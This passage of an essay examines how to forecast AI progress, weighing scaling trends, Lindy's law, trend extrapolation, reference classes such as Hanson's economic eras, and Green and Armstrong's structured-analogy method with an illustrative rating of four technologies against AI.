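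The newer methods have limits of their own. Toby Ord argued early in 2026 that the boost from scaling, which has driven much of AI progress since 2020, would halve in strength. A reader asked in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* whether he meant that it would halve again with each generation of models. Ord answered that the slowdown is hard to describe so simply, because pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning each behave differently. This scepticism is more useful than a general claim that scaling must end, because people can check each method separately.

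### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), compares AI with electricity, mainly to show how slowly people put a new technology to use. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but American factories did not get half their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920. At first, owners used one large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories with a separate motor for each machine.

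Slow adoption of this kind delays a technology's effects without limiting what the technology can do. It affects AI's abilities only by reducing developers' revenue, because companies that are slow to reorganise around AI will also be slow to pay for it, and developers need that money to fund larger models. The AI Futures Project replied that many professionals already use AI. A reader objected that counting users from ChatGPT's launch measures how fast a product spread rather than how fast the technology did, and the same could be said of electric light, which reached shop windows long before electric motors changed factories.

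The essay also suggests that ability at some tasks may have a ceiling near human level. Some tasks certainly do have one, since nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful child, or predict a fair coin. The ceiling in chess turned out to be much higher, and the best programs now play far better than any human champion. Each task therefore needs its own evidence, and people's lack of improvement at a task is weak evidence about the limits of machines.

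In the comments beneath the AI Futures Project's reply, one reader argued that Aristotle, Euler and Einstein seem roughly comparable in intelligence even though the world's population grew enormously between their lifetimes, which suggests that intelligence has a limit. Someone replied that the best mathematician in a group keeps getting better as the group grows from a handful of people to the whole world, and that the top mathematicians do not cluster at one level, as they would if there were a limit.

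We would expect both observations if ability followed a bell curve. The best of 50 million people would be about 5.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 8 billion about 6.3. Multiplying the population by 160 therefore adds less than one standard deviation, so geniuses from different centuries would look alike even if ability had no ceiling. Another commenter pointed out that the human pelvis limits the size of a baby's head, a constraint that doesn't apply to data centres.

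Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI research is advancing as fast as its volume suggests. The number of papers doubles in under two years, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has dominated for most of a decade, and they suspect that the field has settled on a fixed set of ideas. The AI Futures Project replied that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every year, which measures results rather than activity. Transport likewise advanced from oxcarts to bullet trains while wheels kept the same shape. This reply answers the point about papers well, but it is less informative about what would happen if transformers reached a limit, since a field can be very good at refining one design and have little practice in replacing it.

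The project's broader reply is that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, after which limits worked out for today's systems will no longer matter. This argument assumes the disputed feedback loop, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts it.

### How often new methods arrive

Some sceptics accept that AI is improving but think language models can never match people across the board. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects that the first systems to do so will use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) but not be language models, while Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Alexander argues that even if these sceptics are right, the necessary invention may come soon.

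He applies Lindy's law to the history of the field. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance on that scale is sixteen years. The rule also gives a one-in-four chance that the wait is less than a third of the present age, which is about three years for an advance like the transformer and five for one like deep learning. People who think language models will suffice expect to wait roughly that long.

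The arithmetic is right, but the same rule gives a one-in-four chance that the wait will be more than three times the present age, or more than 27 years for the next transformer and 48 for the next deep learning. Alexander considers the rule's estimate an upper bound, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI will soon help them. He accepts that discoveries get harder, but thinks growth in the number of researchers usually cancels this out. Moore's law worked that way for decades. The estimate therefore depends on the number of researchers continuing to grow, which takes money.

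Critics object that even if progress consists of one S-curve after another, nobody can predict how long the flat stretches between them will last. Alexander's own list of landmarks supports this objection, with a gap of 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, an early neural network, and modern deep learning, followed by gaps of seven, five and two years. Someone using Lindy's law in 1976 would have expected a comparable advance by about 1985, but it did not come until 2010. In 2016, the same rule would have put the chance of an advance as large as deep learning within a year at 14%, and the transformer appeared in 2017. Neither outcome is improbable enough to refute the rule, but it is little help in planning for the next five years because it allows for both long and short waits.

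AI has also had long periods of disappointment and reduced funding, known as AI winters, in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. Chess programs still improved smoothly through the second one, mostly because computers kept getting faster.

Alexander's other argument, which doesn't depend on Lindy's law, is that no leading company will risk replacing language models while making them larger keeps improving results. If that stops working, he writes, companies will spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already know about, and then progress will resume from the same point at the same rate. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT largely because developers had to scale it up, but the data centres for the next invention already exist.

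The reasoning models of 2024 fit this account well. They arrived as pretraining was becoming less rewarding, and METR's trend sped up. But they built on language models, which LeCun and Marcus think need to be replaced. A replacement might also run badly on chips designed for transformers. And a stall would frighten investors just when companies most needed money to test alternatives. If it lasted two years instead of a few months, some companies might not be able to pay for the experiments.

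### Whether a trend needs an explanation

Some critics go further and hold that a chart settles nothing without a causal account. Thorstad similarly thinks that nobody can justify a claim of runaway growth in intelligence by projecting current growth rates. Two trends can conflict when both are extended. Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2025. Three more years at that rate would take it from $65 billion to $47 trillion in mid-2029, about 40% of present world output, while the world economy's trend is growth of about 3% a year. The two trends cannot both continue, and neither graph shows which will change. To judge that, a forecaster has to think about what customers are buying and why.

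The usual reply is that causal accounts cannot include methods nobody has invented, and often omit the reason people keep looking for them. An analyst who finds a limit for each driver visible today may therefore wrongly conclude that growth will stop. From the 1980s, engineers repeatedly warned that light was too coarse a tool for printing smaller transistors. Chipmakers moved to shorter wavelengths, put water between the lens and the chip, and printed each layer in several passes. A list of the limits of 1985 equipment would have left out the industry's readiness to pay for such solutions, which the density curve already reflected.

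This reply is persuasive when demand is lasting and people have several ways to meet it. Chips met both conditions. Faster passenger aircraft lacked lasting demand, and American oil production in 1970 lacked a cheap substitute for easily reached oil. Demand for AI is strong at the moment, and there is more than one way to turn computing power into ability, so an analyst who finds a single input near its limit should expect developers to look for a way round it. Money is different because developers need it to find ways round the limits on other inputs.

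The causes of the trend mostly support its continuing for the next year or two, since companies have already ordered many of the chips and begun building many of the data centres. That support weakens towards the end of the decade, when the largest developers may have little of the world's compute left to take over and the spending trend would require trillions of dollars from outside investors. Anyone who extends the trend further is assuming either that AI revenue will grow fast enough to fund the spending or that developers will find much cheaper ways to improve their models, and the evidence for each assumption is different.

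## Choosing which historical comparison counts

Evidence about chips and money covers only the next few years, so for later dates forecasters often rely on how other technologies fared. They then have to decide which technologies to count, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated the problem with an Englishman who has tuberculosis and is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. He belongs to both groups, so one figure is a reason to stay and the other is a reason to move. A doctor could find out how other English people with tuberculosis had fared there. Nobody can do the equivalent for AI, because no earlier technology shares all of its relevant features.

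| Class | Examples | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting engineering | Tall buildings, fast aircraft | Records stall for decades once buyers stop paying for more |
| Computing | Computer chips | Exponential growth for decades, at a rising cost in research |
| Dangerous weapons | Nuclear bombs | A sudden jump and rapid growth, until governments want no more |
| General-purpose technologies | Electricity | Long improvement, with economic effects spread over decades |

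Some of these forecasts are compatible, since AI could improve as steadily as chips and spread as slowly as electricity. But the forecasts from buildings and from chips conflict, since both concern how long performance keeps rising. Averaging the classes doesn't help much, because someone who treats buildings, ships and aircraft as three classes counts stalling three times instead of once.

### Reference class tennis

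Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* for the stalemate between people who choose different historical comparisons. A writer on the forum LessWrong had grouped the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs in a coming new world, all of which had supposedly proved false. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the beginnings of farming and industry, and predicted much faster economic growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life and the start of human design, and would infer that anyone expecting things to go on much as before was being far too cautious.

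Whatever happens, someone can claim to have chosen the right comparison. If a single AI system suddenly becomes much more capable, people will say it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy starts growing faster, they will compare the change to the arrival of farming. If nothing happens, they will compare the predictions to earlier prophecies that failed.

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view, which predicts a case from the results of similar past cases, for ordinary cases. He cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. Asking when they finished last time works better than asking about their plans, because the new essay resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. He thinks no class of cases that includes AI meets this standard. He also suspects that people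 choose a class to fit their conclusion and then say "outside view" to end the discussion.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had argued about AI at length and had never tried to end the discussion. He sees the outside view and the inside view as ends of a scale. The outside view relies on surface features that have proved useful before, and the inside view relies on longer chains of reasoning about what happens inside a system. He asked how reliable concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had been in earlier forecasts.

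The barrel test is a good guide to how much confidence a reference class deserves, but a class that fails it can still be useful. Farmer and Lafond could roughly predict the size of forecasting errors across 53 technologies as different as solar panels and industrial chemicals. A varied class gives a wide range of outcomes, but that is still more informative than having no class. Hanson's preference for surface features doesn't determine which class to use either, since a building's height and a chip's density are both surface features.

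### Hanson's economic eras

Hanson's own reference class is the great accelerations in the history of life and the economy. The table below gives the figures Yudkowsky quotes from him, and its last column divides each doubling time by the next.

| Era | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148 times |
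| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | about 1730 | 58 years at first, 15 now | 57 times |

If the next era brought a similar speed-up, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. When ChatGPT alarmed many people, Hanson (2023) restated his position in *AI risk, again*. If past trends continue, he expects a transition in the next few centuries, probably to an economy dominated by AI, which may then double every few months or faster. He expects the transition to take about a decade, which he thinks gives developers plenty of time to notice in ordinary testing that their systems are not doing what their owners want.

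The entrepreneur Liron Shapira replied in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that he could not see what rule of inference allowed this. To find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth, he argues, one should work out the effects of the blast. A bomb that wrecked the world economy in minutes would break the pattern of slow economic transitions, but this has no bearing on whether humanity would survive. Shapira suspects that people can tell when such a pattern is irrelevant only because they have already analysed the causes. He accepts that past experience can correct a known bias, such as people's optimism when planning a project, but denies that it generally limits what can happen.

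Hanson answered that Shapira offered "no other basis for estimating such rates" and appealed only to uncertainty. Shapira responded that fairly simple programs could in principle achieve almost any outcome by planning, and asked why the path to the first such program should be long.

One way to test Hanson's method is to apply it to the earlier eras. Someone who knew only the first speed-up, of 148 times, would have predicted that farming societies would double about every 1,550 years. They actually doubled every 860 years. Someone who knew the first two speed-ups would have predicted an industrial economy that doubles every three to six years, but it now takes 15. Those are respectable results for a method that ignores causes. But two tests are very few, and Hanson drew the boundaries between eras knowing how history had turned out. The quantity that doubles also changes, from brain size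 to population to economic output.

His dates are even less precise. Brains doubled about 16 times before the hunting era began, hunters about nine times before farming, and farmers seven or eight times before industry. The world economy has doubled between seven and eight times since 1730. If that pattern holds, the next era could begin any time from now until about 2150.

Hanson's conclusion about safety relies most on the ten-year transition, which has the weakest support. No earlier transition was nearly that short, so the figure depends on transitions shrinking along with doubling times. The figure also describes the whole economy, while a single company could train a dangerous model in a few months of otherwise ordinary growth. Hanson also points out that no tiny part of the world has ever suddenly exterminated the rest, but this separate argument would be just as strong if the transition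 took two years.

Shapira's bomb example shows that forecasters can't use a trend in one quantity to answer a question about another, but a trend can still help them predict the same quantity, as it has for the costs of many technologies. Shapira also compares AI to a pile of uranium about to become critical, but existing estimates are too rough to show how close AI is to that point. So he is right that forecasters need some causal understanding to choose a reference class, but he doesn't offer better rates than Hanson's.

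### Whether the dispute is really about history

Fisher and Severini believe evidence about AI alone cannot settle disputes like this one. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, consider it likely. Weak skeptics, such as the forecaster Theodore Modis, also make long-range predictions but expect trends to follow S-curves. Strong skeptics doubt that such predictions mean much. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, deliberately limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years.

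Fisher and Severini say the camps disagree about three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent and whether people could tell; how long a period of history a forecaster should use; and whether innovations will arrive faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up. Fisher and Severini hold that science cannot prove an answer to any of them.

Fisher and Severini draw their evidence from what prominent people in each camp have written. Much of the data in one of Kurzweil's books came from Modis's research, but Kurzweil sees exponential growth where Modis sees the middle of an S-curve. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's reasoning and relied on surveys of experts instead. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators, so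 Fisher and Severini suspect that the answers reflected assumptions similar to Kurzweil's.

This is good evidence that people bring beliefs about history to the data, but not that data cannot change those beliefs. Anyone could check Modis's forecast, and it was wrong. Economists are now trying to measure whether the returns to AI research are high enough for it to sustain itself, which is close to the question of whether innovations outpace bottlenecks. METR's report on Anthropic moved Lifland's forecast by about three years. An AI system that does useful research will speed up research whether or not philosophers agree that it is intelligent.

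Fisher and Severini also argue that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that exponential growth will continue. That is fair to someone who predicts centuries of growth, but less fair to someone who fears the next few doublings. Fisher and Severini are more persuasive when they argue that companies that consider transformative AI inevitable will spend heavily to build it first, which helps keep the trend going.

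### The case against analogies, and for them

*Analogy bank for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, refers readers to Matthew Barnett's warnings that analogies mislead people who mistake them for proof.

Much of the trouble with these analogies comes from choosing them selectively. People who worry about AI sometimes compare training a model to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and attack its owner as an adult. Someone less worried could choose a golden retriever, and the comparison itself doesn't show which animal is the better match. The chimpanzee analogy, like the skyscraper one, illustrates a possible outcome without showing how likely it is.

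Other common comparisons for AI include aliens, the human brain, climate change, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear fission. They suggest very different speeds. Our ancestors' brains took about 1.8 million years to double in volume, climate change unfolds over decades and centuries, and a chain reaction can multiply in a fraction of a second. Each comparison also has obvious faults. Aliens, for example, would share no history with us, whereas language models learn from human writing. Comparing several cases, and listing the differences as well as the similarities, makes it less likely that one vivid example will dominate the debate.

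Defenders of analogies answer that nobody can think about something new without comparing it to something familiar. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that all thinking depends on analogy. Critics of analogies tend to use them too. For example, someone who describes future AI systems as born into human society and shaped to fill human roles is comparing them to children. Readers may find this implicit comparison harder to challenge than an open one. Even extrapolating a trend treats the future as similar to the past.

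This defends analogies as a way of thinking rather than as evidence. But if people cannot avoid making comparisons, it is worth knowing whether they can learn to make better ones.

### An experiment with structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested a way of choosing historical comparisons. Their working paper of the same title, Green and Armstrong (2004), includes a story that shows why it might help. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and some colleagues were designing a school curriculum, and their predictions of how long a proposal would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member of the group to think of similar projects. The member recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The group's own project took eight years.

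The procedure has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how close they are.
4. The experts list similarities and differences, rate each analogy from 0 to 10, and match its outcome to one on the list.
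5. The administrator turns the ratings into a forecast, using a rule chosen in advance.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised most of the conflicts so that experts would not recognise them. Each structured forecast was the outcome of the analogy that an expert had rated highest. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using their unaided judgement and an expected 28% for random guessing. The structured forecasts did better in seven of the eight conflicts.

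Accuracy rose to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though this figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Neither years of experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with colleagues helped. In another study by the same researchers, confident forecasts were right 28% of the time and hesitant ones 41%, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

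The fixed rule also did better than the experts' own conclusions. In 22 cases, experts made predictions that contradicted their own analogies. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time using the same analogies. Green and Armstrong tried four other rules that used all the analogies instead of just the closest, and these were right only 39 or 40% of the time.

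The 60% figure needs the most caution. The researchers did not randomly assign which experts had several analogies or direct experience, so those who had them may have been better forecasters anyway. Eight conflicts are also a small sample, and each had a short list of possible endings. The experiment doesn't show that the method works for forecasting a technology over ten years, which is a different task.

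Green and Armstrong's later use of the method shows how it can go wrong. They applied it to global warming, seeking past cases of "widespread alarm" over predictions of serious harm, and collected 26. The statistician Andrew Gelman examined the two he knew best in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013). Green and Armstrong had coded the warnings about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes, as wrong in direction, as if radon prevented cancer. Gelman believed it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. A commenter noticed that they had coded none of the 26 forecasts as accurate, which made the procedure very unlikely to forecast that the warnings about warming were right.

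### Rating four technologies against AI

The same method can be applied to whether the best AI systems will keep improving substantially over the next ten years or nearly stop. The table considers buildings, aircraft and nuclear power at about the point where each stalled, and chips in the middle of their long rise. The ratings are invented to represent an investor who cares most about who will pay for further progress and an engineer who cares most about how the technology improves.

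| Case | Similarity to AI | Difference from AI | Next ten years | Investor | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall buildings, 1931 | Costly projects that need confident investors | Extra height added little of use | Stalled | 6 | 2 |
| Jet aircraft, 1965 | Each advance was harder to pay for | Missiles and satellites could do the same jobs | Stalled | 5 | 3 |
| Nuclear power, 1990 | Huge sites, planned years ahead | Better reactors still sold the same electricity | Stalled | 7 | 3 |
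| Computer chips, 1990 | Growing research effort, with several ways to improve | Density was easier to measure than AI ability | Continued | 6 | 8 |

Under the rule from the experiment, the investor would use nuclear power as the comparison and predict a stall, while the engineer would use chips and predict continued progress. If the investor raised the rating for chips from 6 to 8, the investor would also predict continued progress.

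Another rule gives each case a weight equal to its rating. If $s_i$ is the rating of case $i$, the share of the total that supports continued progress is

$$\frac{\text{sum of } s_i \text{ for cases that continued}}{\text{sum of all } s_i}$$

This gives 6/24, or 25%, for the investor and 8/16, or 50%, for the engineer. It is less sensitive to small changes, since raising the investor's rating for chips to 8 increases the investor's figure only from 25% to 31%. But it depends heavily on which cases are listed. Three of these four stalled, so continued progress can get more than half the weight only if a rater scores chips above the other three combined. Solar panel prices have fallen for more than forty years. If both raters gave solar panels a 6, adding them to the list would raise the investor's figure to 40% and the engineer's to 64%.

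The choice of dates matters even more. Nobody in 1931 knew that the building record was about to stall, and people cite that year only because it did. A fairer rule would compare each trend at the age AI's has reached now, which is about seven years if it began in 2019. The building spurt was seven years old in 1907, and the record kept rising until 1931. Nuclear capacity, counted from about 1970, was seven years old in 1977 and grew quickly until 1990. Chips had decades of progress left at that age. Only the jet trend, counted from its acceleration in 1956, was about to stall.

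With those dates and the original ratings, the share for continued progress is 79% for the investor and 81% for the engineer. Their disagreement about similarity now barely affects the result, because nuclear power and buildings support the same forecast as chips. This version probably overstates the chance of continued progress, since trends that end within a few years rarely become famous enough to be listed.

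These four cases are also a poor test because everyone in the debate knows how they ended, so a rater can see which scores lead to which forecast. In a better exercise, one group would choose the cases and set the dates by a fixed rule, and another would rate the cases' similarity from descriptions without names or outcomes. Green and Armstrong's results also suggest recruiting people with direct experience, such as engineers who planned reactors in the 1970s or worked on several generations of chips. They would know whether buyers were already losing interest before the trend slowed, the comparison an investor in AI would most need.
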